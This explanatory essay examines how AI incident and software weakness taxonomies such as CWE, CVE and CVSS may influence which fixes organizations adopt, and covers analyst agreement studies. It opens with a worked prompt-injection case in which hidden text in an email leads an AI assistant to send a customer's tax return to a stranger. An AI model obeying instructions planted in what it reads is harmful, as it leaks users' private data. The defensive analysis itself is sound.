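# How AI Incident Taxonomies Shape Which Safety Fixes Organizations Adopt

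## How a label could change a repair

An AI incident taxonomy is a set of categories, with rules for assigning cases to them, for sorting events in which an AI system contributes to harm. Public databases of AI failures use such taxonomies, and lawmakers have written their own harm categories into reporting rules. The practice is older in computer security, where analysts have since 2006 shared a public list of the types of mistakes that cause software flaws. The people who build these taxonomies usually expect that an organization that names a failure correctly will go on to repair the right thing. They may be right, but organizations may also choose a repair because it is cheap or readily available and fill in the category afterward.

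Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that can read a customer's email, open files in the customer's cloud storage and send email. A customer asks it to summarize their unread messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to find last year's tax return and email it to a given address. The model follows the instruction as if the customer had written it and sends the tax return.

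### Incidents, vulnerabilities and weaknesses

The leak is an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that definitions of the term differ mainly on whether to include harm that almost happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts near harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that lead to harm, directly or indirectly. So if a mail server had rejected the outgoing message, the database could still list the case, but a repository that follows the OECD definition would not.

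The event was possible because of a vulnerability, an exploitable flaw in a specific product. The vulnerability exists from the day the product ships, whether or not anyone sends the email. A weakness is more general. CWE's glossary describes it as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. For example, a missing permission check is a weakness that can occur as easily in payroll software as in AI assistants.

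Security people keep track of these things through a handful of institutions with confusingly similar initials.

| Name | What it is | Its part in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | Public list of individual vulnerabilities | One numbered record for this flaw in this assistant |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | Public list of more than 900 weakness types, run by the nonprofit MITRE | The entry for the type of mistake, perhaps "missing authorization" |
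| CNA (CVE Numbering Authority) | Organization with permission to publish CVE records | Quite possibly the company that sells the assistant |
| NVD (National Vulnerability Database) | US government database that adds details to CVE records | A severity score, a list of affected products, a weakness label |

The vendor has considerable influence in this arrangement. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to issue a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher up in the program decides instead. The record must state the flaw's type or cause unless the CNA could not determine one, and the rules recommend using CWE for this. SecurityWeek's news article *CISA* (2025) reported more than 460 CNAs, so many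 organizations apply the same list.

The US standards agency NIST, which runs the NVD, used to aim to review every record. It abandoned that aim in April 2026, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any previous year. Abdullahi (2026) counted more than 100,000 disclosures in 2026. NIST now adds details to flaws in priority groups and lists the rest without them. For much of the CVE list, then, the only weakness label is likely to be the one that the vendor or another CNA supplied.

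### Harm labels and cause labels

A harm-based label describes what damage an incident did and to whom, while a cause-based label describes why the incident happened. Sidhu and colleagues divide the main AI taxonomies into these two types. They class the framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as harm-based, with categories such as financial loss and human-rights violations. They class the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy as cause-based; its annotators name a technical cause and mark it as known or potential. They see no conflict in using both types, since each gives different information about an incident.

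Not every cause label helps an engineer, though. The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of AI risks, records which entity caused a risk, whether it was intentional, and when it occurred. For the tax return, an analyst might accurately write that a human acted on purpose after deployment, but this wouldn't show what to change.

Security analysts also have trouble separating harm from cause. Root cause mapping assigns a vulnerability to the weakness behind it, and CWE's guidance on it warns against two kinds of phrase that look like causes. "Gain privileges" describes a result, and "unauthenticated remote attacker" describes who can carry out the attack. An example that does name a cause is "missing authentication". The guidance acknowledges that the field does not yet do this mapping accurately at scale.

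### Repairs to the model and repairs around it

A model-level defense changes the model's behavior or screens its text. The company could retrain the model to ignore instructions in emails, add a warning to its standing instructions, or filter its input. An architectural defense changes what the surrounding system lets the model read, reach or do. The company could restrict the assistant to addresses in the customer's contacts, or cut off its access to files while it reads mail from strangers. Any other reaction is an organizational response, such as a new policy, staff training, an apology, a legal settlement or withdrawal of the product.

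The model-level repairs make the model less likely to follow the hidden line, while the architectural repairs limit the damage if it does. Suppose retraining cuts the attack's success rate from one email in ten to one in a thousand. An attacker who emails enough customers will still obtain some tax returns. Under the contacts-only rule, the assistant can't send anything to a stranger's address, even if the model follows the hidden line every time. However, the rule also prevents the customer from having the assistant write to a new client.

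Filters are harder to classify as model-level or architectural. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers run automated classifiers that screen a system's inputs and outputs. These classifiers belong with the model-level defenses, even though they are separate programs and appear outside the model on a diagram, because they judge text, which an attacker can reword, and they don't change what the assistant is able to do. A rule that strips every attachment from mail to unknown addresses, regardless of the text, is architectural, even if the company builds it into the same software. Some designs are both, such as a classifier whose alarm switches off the assistant's permission to send. A confirmation button is architectural only as long as customers read what they are confirming before they click.

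### One email, four labels

Suppose that four people at the company write up the tax return.

The privacy officer files the incident as a privacy harm, specifically a disclosure of personal financial data. The natural next steps are to tell the customer, ask the recipient to delete the file, and review the company's data policy. These are organizational responses, and the label does not indicate what technical fix, if any, is needed.

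A researcher on the model team files the incident as prompt injection, the usual name for text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. That label implies that the model misread its input, so the researcher proposes more training against such emails and a filter to catch them.

A security engineer files the incident as missing authorization, the check on whether a given actor may use a given resource. The assistant held all of the customer's rights, and nothing checked whether a request from a stranger's email should be allowed to use those rights. The engineer wants the system to check permissions before sending.

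The head of customer support files it as user error, because the customer had connected the entire file store, and proposes a clearer help page. This label is the most open to dispute. Under the CVE Program's rules, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorized user makes. Whether there is a flaw to record could therefore depend on whether the customer turned file access on or it was already on.

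All four could be right. CWE's glossary defines a "composite" as a vulnerability that needs several weaknesses at once, so that removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. The email case looks like a composite of a model that follows strangers' instructions and a system that lets it send anything anywhere. On that reading, the company can repair either. The glossary also defines a "chain", in which an initial error exposes a later one and counts as the root cause. An analyst who sees a chain starting with the hidden text will name the model's mistake as the root cause and treat the permission check as secondary.

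### Five routes from category to repair

Social scientists have long argued that categories have consequences. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems, Bowker and Star (1999) wrote that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". In one of their examples, US immigration officials sorted people by race and class, and the law turned that sorting into a quota system. Nothing that direct links an incident's label to an engineer's fix, so any influence on repairs must work in a more specific way. There are at least five possible ways.

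How an event is categorized can determine whether anyone records it. The CVE Program's rules forbid CNAs to base the decision to assign a number solely on the technology being AI, so the assistant is eligible. But under the same rules, getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. If the email got past an injection filter the company already ran, the company could cite that rule and decline to issue a number. The security engineer who describes a missing permission check has a much stronger case for getting a number. A flaw without a record may still be repaired, but outsiders will find it harder to ask for the repair.

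A label could also change a repair by determining which team handles the problem. In most companies a ticket marked "prompt injection" would go to the people who train the model, and one marked "missing authorization" to the people who run the platform. Each team tends to repair what it controls. CWE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* makes a similar claim, that how a security problem is described influences where attention goes. It offers this as a reason for having CWE but doesn't test it.

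Labels can also change repairs by changing which incidents are counted together. CWE's mapping guidance says accurate labels will show where investment and policy can remove whole classes of vulnerability, rather than patching them one at a time. A manager who sees forty cases of missing authorization in a year may pay for a new permission system. If the same cases are filed under "privacy harm" with lost laptops and misaddressed letters, the count gives the manager no reason to do so. But the CVE rules tell CNAs to assign separate CVE IDs to flaws that can be fixed independently, so someone's idea of the repair has already shaped the counts.

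A category can also include suggested remedies. CWE entries may list mitigations alongside the definition, and an engineer in a hurry may well start from that list. How much this helps depends on how specific the label is. CWE arranges weaknesses in four levels of abstraction, from "pillar" (the broadest) through "class" and "base" to "variant". Its glossary describes a base weakness as one with enough detail to infer methods of detection and prevention. Pillar and class entries are less detailed, and CWE advises analysts to use base or variant entries where they can.

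Finally, a category can trigger a duty. Sidhu and colleagues explain that under the European Union's AI Act, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the type of harm: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days otherwise. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The tax return leak would fall outside the Californian definition. It might fall inside the European one, if the Act covers the product and the leak infringes an obligation that protects fundamental rights. These are mostly categories of harm, and they require a company to report the incident but not to fix the permissions. Purchasing rules could put more pressure on companies to fix causes, for example if a large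 customer refused any product with an unfixed flaw of a particular CWE type.

### The rival explanation

The choice of repair could also determine the label. Suppose the company already has a filter team and a weekly retraining schedule, while a permission system would take two quarters to build and break a feature that customers like. The company will choose the filter, and whoever completes the incident record can then pick "prompt injection" because it fits that repair. To avoid blame, the vendor also has a reason to prefer "user error" to "missing authorization," which comes close to an admission of fault.

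The anthropologist Allan Young, cited by Bowker and Star, found that American psychiatrists increasingly used the terms in their diagnostic handbook with each other and with their accounting departments, though they often did not believe in the categories. A label can therefore appear throughout the paperwork and have little to do with treatment.

The timing of software disclosure also gives the rival explanation some support. The CVE Program's rules list an embargo as a common element of disclosure policies, which gives the vendor time to prepare a fix before anyone publishes the flaw. The repair may well exist before the public label does, in which case the label cannot have caused it. The label could still affect the next repair through counts or remedy lists, and the informal name that engineers used in the first meeting could have mattered a good deal. So a match between labels and fixes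 proves little by itself. Better evidence would come from cases where the label changed while costs and tools stayed the same, or where people with the same facts and different taxonomies recommended different repairs.

### Measuring agreement between analysts

Labels can influence repairs consistently only if different analysts would give the same case the same label. The standard measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa. Jacob Cohen designed it to correct for the agreement that raters would reach by guessing, as McHugh recounts in *Interrater reliability* (2012).

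Two analysts read the same 100 incidents and label each one "model" or "system", according to where they think the fault lay.

| | Analyst B: "model" | Analyst B: "system" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: "model" | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Analyst A: "system" | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 incidents, so observed agreement, p, is 0.80. Each says "model" 70% of the time. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would say "model" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and both would say "system" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement, pₑ, is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

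κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. How much agreement is enough depends on the use, but the University of York's teaching handout *Cohen's Kappa* gives a common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "good", and cautions that the scale is only a guide.

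Kappa also depends on how common each category is, which matters when comparing studies. If the two analysts again agree on 80 of the 100 incidents, but each now uses "model" 90 times, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to about −0.11. With those totals, all 80 agreements are on "model". The 80% agreement figure alone doesn't show that the analysts never agree on a "system" case.

Nor does a high kappa make the labels right. If both analysts copy the cause from the vendor's press release, they will agree perfectly.

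## Documents: how software weaknesses came to be classified

The security engineer in the email example could file the leak as missing authorization because CWE already had an entry with that name. Researchers had been sorting security flaws for thirty years before CWE's first draft. Each group used different criteria, depending on whose work it hoped to change. Often that was someone other than the person who repairs the flaw.

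### Two projects from the 1970s

*Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) examined three operating systems for large shared computers, including the two most common in the US government. An operating system on such a machine has to protect each user's programs and data from other users, but an experienced programmer could usually get around that protection. The project, Research in Secured Operating Systems (RISOS), sorted the flaws into seven categories by what the operating system got wrong. It might check a user's request incompletely, check it by different rules in different routines, or let it change after checking it. It might also leave confidential data where another user could read it, fail to establish who was asking, or set limits that users could exceed. The seventh category covered any other exploitable logic error.

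In their example of a request that changes after the check, a user asks the system to read a file into the user's part of memory. The system confirms that the memory address belongs to the user, then queues the request because the device is busy. While the request waits, the user replaces the address with one inside the operating system. When the device is free, the system reads the file to the new address, and the user's data overwrites the system's instructions.

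According to the report's abstract, the classification gives a clearer understanding of security flaws and helps in analyzing new systems. The foreword expresses the hope that the document as a whole will make the same flaw less likely to reappear in one system after another. But Abbott and colleagues grouped the repairs separately from the categories, by who or what would carry them out: hardware, software, users or managers. They observed that administrative and physical measures, such as restricting access to terminals, usually came first because they were fairly easy and cheap. That order is unrelated to the seven categories and fits the rival explanation that organizations choose repairs by cost.

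The Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California aimed to make the search for flaws depend much less on the searcher's expertise and motivation, and to automate it if possible. Bisbey and Hollingworth set out this aim in the project's 1978 final report, *Protection Analysis*. *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation*, by Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek, explains the underlying idea, which was to write formal descriptions of error types, or "patterns", and look for matches in existing systems.

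*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) reports that the project recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems and reduced ten initial categories to four. The project fell short of the researchers' hopes because the technique proved difficult to automate. Later authors borrowed the categories, even though the error database was never published and no longer exists.

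### Sorting by origin, time and place

Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory collected 50 previously published flaws and classified each one by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it was. They wrote that a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory" of the things it sorts, so anyone who wants to use a collection of flaws to answer a particular question has to design the categories for that question.

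The answer to their first question can guide spending. If most flaws are accidents, an organization can reasonably put more money into code review and testing. If most of the serious ones are deliberate, those measures will help much less, and the money might do more good if spent on penetration testing, virus detection and hiring trustworthy programmers. In their collection, 32 of the 50 flaws were accidental, and 22 dated from the requirements or design stage. They declined to draw conclusions from these counts because they had picked the cases for variety and some were quite old.

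For the location categories, they considered using security functions such as access checking. They instead chose the ordinary divisions of an operating system, such as memory management and file management, partly because a reviewer can more easily identify all the code that belongs to one of those. The way operating system code was already divided therefore shaped the taxonomy.

They also describe a flaw that stayed in place after people understood it. An early operating system ran some code from users' memory with full system privileges. By the time anyone recognized this as a security problem, removing it would have made the system incompatible with a lot of other software, and nobody fixed it.

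### One flaw in several classes

Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, applied a stricter standard modeled on biology. Each flaw should have exactly one place in a taxonomy, as each animal species has one place in the tree of kingdoms, orders and genera. They wanted this so that analysts could count the flaws in each class and direct effort to the largest classes.

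They then tried classifying two security flaws under the RISOS scheme, the Protection Analysis scheme and Taimur Aslam's 1995 scheme for Unix faults. Under each scheme, an analyst could classify each flaw in more than one way, depending on whose viewpoint the analyst took and how much detail they considered.

The address swap from the RISOS report shows how this happens, and why it could matter for repairs.

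| What the analyst looks at | RISOS category | Repair that the category suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence, from check to use | Asynchronous validation | Copy the request to memory that the user can't change, then check the copy |
| Only the routine that finally reads the file | Incomplete parameter validation | Check the address again just before using it |
| The system's behavior in outline | Exploitable logic error | None in particular |

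All three descriptions are accurate, but the repairs aren't equally good. A second check leaves the user less time to swap the address, though a fast enough program could still do it. Copying the request first removes the opportunity.

Landwehr and colleagues had already conceded some of this, remarking that they could have counted failures to identify a user as validation errors and that assigning a flaw to a category may rest on fine distinctions. Such overlap does little harm to a reviewer with a checklist, who may even be more likely to find a flaw listed under two headings. But it is a serious problem for a manager who compares counts, because two analysts could sort the same flaws differently and disagree about which category is largest.

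Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, later tried to avoid the problem by breaking each vulnerability into small "primitive conditions". If an engineer prevents the conditions from holding, the vulnerability can't occur, even if nobody knew about it. In the address swap, one such condition might be that users can write to a request after the system has checked it. An engineer could remove that condition without deciding which class the flaw belongs to.

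### A vocabulary for comparing scanners

By 2005, companies were selling tools that scan source code for security flaws, but buyers had no good way to compare them because the vendors had no common names for the flaws. MITRE had grouped flaws for its own work on the CVE list, but MITRE's *History* calls those groups too rough to describe what a scanner can do.

The replacement was the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers (*PLOVER*). Christey (2006) built its categories from cases, sorting more than 1,400 real vulnerabilities from the CVE list (MITRE's later accounts say more than 1,500) into 290 types. His definitions separate the mistake in the product, what the attacker does to exploit it, and the consequence. He also distinguished primary mistakes from "resultant" ones, which exist only because of something earlier. Under CWE's mapping guidance, analysts are still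 expected to make similar distinctions.

Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw presented *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* in November 2005. According to MITRE's *Sources*, its purpose was to teach developers to recognize the kinds of coding error that lead to vulnerabilities. It has seven broad "kingdoms", such as input validation and misuse of programming interfaces, plus an eighth, and each kingdom divides into narrower "phyla". The scheme favors concrete problems that a tool can detect over abstract ones, so what scanners could find helped determine what the taxonomy contained.

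In *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* (2005), Martin, Christey and Jarzombek proposed turning PLOVER into a public standard, which became CWE. They wanted a "measuring stick" for scanners. Vendors would state which entries their tools could find, buyers would compare those lists, testers would verify the claims, and governments and companies would cite the entries in contracts. They also mention mitigation and prevention, but most of the paper is about buying and testing tools.

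CWE, then, was first supposed to improve decisions about which scanner to buy. Those decisions could still affect repairs indirectly, because programmers can't fix a flaw that nobody has found, and vendors that compete to cover more of a list have a reason to search for the weaknesses on it.

### From one tree to levels

CWE's first public draft appeared on March 15, 2006. The early drafts had a single tree, with branches from PLOVER, *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, Landwehr and colleagues, and others. Christey (2008) reports in *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views* that many people had taken turns maintaining the tree and had classified weaknesses inconsistently. Users had trouble finding the right entry, and some chose one by its name even though the description clearly didn't match.

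Version 1.0 of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), released in September 2008, offered separate "views" of the same entries. The Development view groups weaknesses under headings familiar to programmers, such as error handling or web problems. The Research view groups them by the faulty behavior and the resource it affects, and deliberately leaves out where the flaw appears and how to detect or mitigate it.

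Christey shows the difference with an entry from Java business software, where a program can declare a stored record, such as a customer account, accessible from other machines. The old tree listed this mistake under "J2EE Environment Issues", which identifies only the technology involved. For the Research view, the team classified it by what goes wrong. The declaration makes a resource more widely accessible than the programmer intended, so they moved the entry under "Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere". The new heading at least suggests narrowing access, and it would apply equally to systems that don't use Java.

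The table follows one branch of the Research view down through CWE's four levels, leaving out an intermediate step. A buffer is a block of memory that a program sets aside for data.

| Level | Entry | What it describes | Mapping mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-664 | Improper control of a resource during its lifetime | Discouraged |
| Class | CWE-119 | Operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer | Discouraged |
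| Base | CWE-787 | Writing outside the buffer | Allowed |
| Variant | CWE-121 | Writing outside a buffer on the stack, where a program keeps track of its running functions | Allowed |

The mapping mark is CWE's advice on whether to use an entry as the label for a vulnerability. "Allowed" entries are suitable. "Allowed-with-Review" means the analyst should first read the notes and look for something more specific. "Discouraged" entries are usually too broad, and "Prohibited" entries, such as headings and retired entries, are not usable weaknesses. Missing authorization, the engineer's label for the tax return leak, is a Class marked Allowed-with-Review, so the engineer should look for a narrower entry before using it.

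The level at which a weakness is labeled could affect the repair. "Improper control of a resource" suggests no particular fix, while "out-of-bounds write" suggests checking lengths before writing. The stack entry also suggests a compiler feature that detects damage to the stack, though this would not protect buffers elsewhere in memory. The broader levels are useful for adding up the specific labels. Someone who counts all the vulnerabilities below the Class might conclude that the company should switch to a programming language that enforces the bounds of every buffer.

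Bishop and Bailey's objection still applies to this structure, because some entries in version 1.0 had more than one parent. Christey's example is a Java cleanup routine that omits a required step, which is both a failure to follow a specification and a failure to release a resource. He suspected such cases reflected differences of perspective, and the team kept both parents.

### Rankings, standards and contracts

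MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* contains hundreds of weaknesses and includes Top 25 lists to help readers decide where to start. The 2009 edition, produced with the training organization SANS, was followed by editions in 2010 and 2011, then one every year from 2019 to 2025. The early rankings relied on expert judgment. MITRE now ranks weaknesses by how common they are in vulnerability records and by their average severity, so the ranking's accuracy depends on how accurately those records are labeled.

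The same page shows how far the vocabulary has spread. It matches CWE entries to the ISA/IEC 62443 requirements for industrial control systems, the CERT coding standards for C, Java and Perl, a set of software quality measures, and the OWASP Top Ten list of web application risks. These matches let a company translate between its scanner's output and a standard. They don't establish that the standards were based on CWE, or that following them changes what a company repairs.

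The evidence on purchasing is weaker. Martin and colleagues reported in 2005 that buyers in large government and private organizations were moving to require reviews for known flaw types in future contracts. But they were arguing for the list, and they were describing buyers' plans. A contract that made payment conditional on the seller fixing a named weakness would be much better evidence that the list influenced repairs.

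CWE's anniversary report sums up its claim about descriptions and attention in one sentence: "Language changes the mental model." This is a claim about influence, not a measurement. A test might compare development teams that use the vocabulary with similar teams that don't.

Joe Jarzombek, who represented the Department of Homeland Security when it first sponsored CWE, gives a more modest account of the project in the report. He says that CVE supports tracking and remediation, while CWE helps developers and tools reduce recurring mistakes before products ship. If he is right, researchers looking for CWE's effects should study the design of the next product instead of comparing labels with the patches for the same flaws.

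### Stricter definitions, and CWE 5.0

NIST's Bugs Framework is a rival scheme whose definitions are meant to be strict enough to leave analysts much less choice. It describes every weakness as a cause, an operation and a consequence, using fixed lists of terms. The consequence of one weakness becomes the cause of the next, until the last one produces the security failure. Suppose a programmer forgets to check the length of some input, and the program moves its writing position past the end of a buffer and writes there. In the framework's terms, only the missing check is a bug, and the later causes are resulting faults. Repairing the bug resolves the vulnerability, while intervening later only mitigates it.

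This ties the label to the repair more closely than CWE does. It also requires more of the analyst, who has to know what happened at each step in the code. A vendor can find that out, but an outsider with a two-sentence public description often can't.

CWE has since made some of its own distinctions more explicit. MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) announced the current version on October 28. It lists 956 weaknesses, up from 808 in September 2019, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 3.4 Now Available* (2019). The larger change is in the data model, the structure in which CWE stores each entry.

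An entry can now list its "dimensions", the aspects of a weakness that it concerns, such as a behavior, a resource or a type of technology. A link between two entries can include the dimension on which they differ. For the stack overflow and the out-of-bounds write above it, that dimension is presumably the resource, since the behavior is the same. A new "Overlaps" relationship marks the uncommon cases in which entries partly describe the same thing, so maintainers can record the kind of ambiguity that Bishop and Bailey complained about even where they can't remove it.

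MITRE also renamed "categories" as "groupings", because people kept confusing them with Classes, which are broad weaknesses. A grouping is only a heading that collects related entries. Christey complained in 2008 that "SQL injection", a common name for a database flaw, describes the attack and not the mistake. Draft test data from MITRE (2026) includes a way to mark an alternative name as "Attack-Focused".

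CWE entries already tied mitigations to phases of software development. The change that bears most directly on repairs is that entries for AI and hardware can now use phases specific to those fields to describe mitigations, how a weakness arises, and how to detect it. An entry could therefore suggest a fix at a stage that ordinary software doesn't have.

Many organizations may not see all of this for some time. The new format can break tools that read the old one, so MITRE released a parallel version, 4.21, in which some of the added detail appears only as notes. Neither release adds a field for recording the repair a vendor made.

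## Agreement studies: do analysts label software flaws the same way?

Bishop and Bailey showed that one flaw can fit several classes, but they used only two examples. To find out how often analysts disagree in practice, researchers can give several people the same flaws and compare their labels, or they can compare existing labels with a reference label reached by more careful work. The two methods can give quite different results because analysts can agree on a wrong label, and two organizations can disagree without either being wrong if one picked a broader entry.

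### Inspectors on one project

El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, tested a scheme for classifying programming defects in general, not just security flaws. The scheme was adapted from IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification and had eleven types, such as documentation, interface and memory. The data came from a German company's project to write a data analysis program of about 30,000 lines. As part of their normal work, two inspectors independently read the code before each review meeting, listed the defects they found and gave each one a type. El Emam and Wieczorek then compared the inspectors' classifications.

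Two pairs of inspectors, with one inspector in common, reached kappas of 0.66 and 0.82. El Emam and Wieczorek count a kappa above 0.6 as good and above 0.75 as excellent. The pair with the lower score often disagreed over whether a defect was an "assignment" or a "data" problem, and developers said they sometimes had trouble telling these apart too. Merging the two types raised that pair's kappa to 0.73. Merging works well if both types call for the same repair, but otherwise it raises the kappa by removing a distinction that someone needs.

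The inspectors logged 605 defects, but both members of a pair had found only 140 of them, because they specialized in different kinds. El Emam and Wieczorek simulated how the inspectors would have classified the rest, under pessimistic assumptions, and kappa almost never dropped to 0.6. The large share of documentation defects in the sample is a better reason for caution, because a missing comment is presumably easier to classify than a mistake in the program's logic.

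El Emam and Wieczorek describe IBM's approach as characterizing a defect by its fix, and the project added types such as "naming conventions" because these seemed to need different actions from the rest. Two inspectors who would make the same correction will therefore tend to choose the same type. Their agreement shows that people can apply such a scheme consistently, but not that the label influences the repair, because the inspectors more or less derive the label from the repair.

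### Short lists and shared criteria

Studies that use CWE labels often report even higher agreement, though on easier tasks. For *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), a study of GitHub's AI coding assistant, one of the researchers and a doctoral student from the same department checked programs for each weakness on a fixed list and marked it present or absent, with a kappa of 0.962. For *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023), two authors read 200 comments that programmers had made on each other's code in the open-source project Nova. They judged whether each comment was clearly about security and fitted one of the CWE definitions on their list, and reached a kappa of 0.87. One of them then labeled the rest of the nearly 21,000 comments, consulting the other only when unsure.

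Both figures describe yes-or-no judgments, but an analyst completing a CVE record has to pick from all the entries in CWE. Two analysts who agree that a flaw is a memory error may still pick different entries.

Agreement was much lower in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019), for which three reviewers examined code posted on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Before discussion, they reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 (Fleiss' kappa is the counterpart of Cohen's for more than two raters). They may have disagreed mainly about whether code was vulnerable at all, rather than which CWE entry fitted it. The researchers settled the cases by group discussion and majority vote, and the manual work took 868 hours.

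None of these studies tested CWE directly. Such a test would give several analysts who don't work together the same vulnerabilities and the full CWE list, then compare their choices before they could confer. The closest evidence on such analysts comes from related tasks, such as rating a vulnerability's severity or urgency.

### Why colleagues agree more than strangers

CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, describes a trial of SSVC in *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*. SSVC is a method for deciding how soon to act on a vulnerability. An analyst answers a series of questions, such as whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, and a decision tree turns the answers into a recommendation. Disagreement about the recommendation would affect repairs more directly than disagreement about a CWE label, because the recommendation concerns when to act.

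Six analysts, five of whom had designed the method, used it to assess nine vulnerabilities, once as the product's supplier and once as an organization that uses the product. They worked from the same fact sheets and met to discuss their differences before calculating the results. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.81 on whether anyone was exploiting the flaw, but only 0.12 on how badly an attack could affect safety. On the final recommendation, it was 0.23 in the supplier role and 0.30 in the user role. The designers then made about ten changes to the method, including dropping one question, but did not repeat the test.

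CERT/CC expects that even these figures are somewhat too high, because the analysts came from one organization. The five designers shared assumptions they had never written down, and the sixth analyst exposed two of them. In earlier informal trials, people who disagreed about an answer had often understood the facts differently, which is why everyone got the same fact sheets.

Co-authors who label flaws for a paper have similar advantages. They have usually discussed the criteria, they read the same evidence, and they often choose from a short list. Analysts at different organizations may not even define the same terms the same way. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, says that "authentication" and "authorization" have no universally accepted definitions and that people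 often confuse them. Authentication usually means checking who someone is, and authorization usually means checking what they may do. An engineer at one company might label the tax return leak as missing authorization while an engineer at another labels it as missing authentication, even if both had the same fix in mind.

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 people who use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to eight questions about a vulnerability into a severity score from 0 to 10. Of the respondents, 59% said they used CVSS to decide which vulnerabilities to deal with first.

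Each participant scored four vulnerabilities from written descriptions. In one, an attacker plants a script in a web page, and the script runs in the browser of anyone who visits. Participants had to decide whether this attack requires any action by a user. Visiting the page counts as an action in the official CVSS examples, and 58% of participants answered accordingly, while 42% thought the attack required none. Their agreement was 0.02 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on whether an attack could affect anything beyond the vulnerable component, for all five vulnerabilities on which Wunder and colleagues examined that question.

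Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy, but participants who said they consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate.

Wunder and colleagues deliberately focused on CVSS questions that experts had called difficult, so analysts may agree more on the others. CWE labels could also be more consistent than severity scores, because they describe a mistake in the product and require fewer guesses about how a customer uses it. But the survey suggests that long experience and a published standard are not enough to make analysts in different places agree.

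### Two organizations, one record

The NVD routinely compares the weakness labels that CNAs supply with its own. According to NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels*, an analyst reads the public description and the linked references and picks a weakness, and a second, usually more experienced, analyst reviews the choice. Software then compares the analysts' labels with the CNA's on the CNA's 40 most recent relevant records. A CNA that matches at least 70% of the time becomes a "contributor", and one that matches at least 95% becomes a "provider". The NVD audits a provider's information less often, according to its *Collaborative Vulnerability Metadata Acceptance Process (CVMAP)* (2022).

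The NVD uses only about 130 of the CWE entries, so the comparison leniently counts a match when a CNA picks a narrower entry that falls under the NVD's choice.

Even so, the security firm VulnCheck matched on only 25 of 42 labels, or 59.5%, in NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026). In 17 of the 25 matches the two labels were identical, and in the other eight VulnCheck's was narrower. One of the mismatches, CWE-1282 against CWE-1284, may be no more than a mistyped digit. Others are more serious. For one record, VulnCheck chose missing authentication and the NVD chose SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as part of a database command. An engineer who had only the label would add a login check in one case and rewrite the database query in the other. (The product may well have needed both.)

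Figures like this vary by CNA and can be based on very few cases. NVD's *CWE Statistics for SEC Consult Vulnerability Lab as of 10/22/2024* (2024) records two matches out of three.

A mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong. The NVD's analysts work mainly from public text, while the CNA may have the source code. The program could also raise agreement without making labels more accurate. The NVD sends each CNA its results and invites it to adjust, so a CNA that wants to become a provider has a reason to copy the NVD's labeling habits, even the bad ones.

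### How the 2026 audit works

Finding out which labels are right requires looking at the code. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities that were disclosed between 2017 and 2026 and had a public fix. Because no team could read that many patches by hand, they built CWEAgent, a tool made up of several language models.

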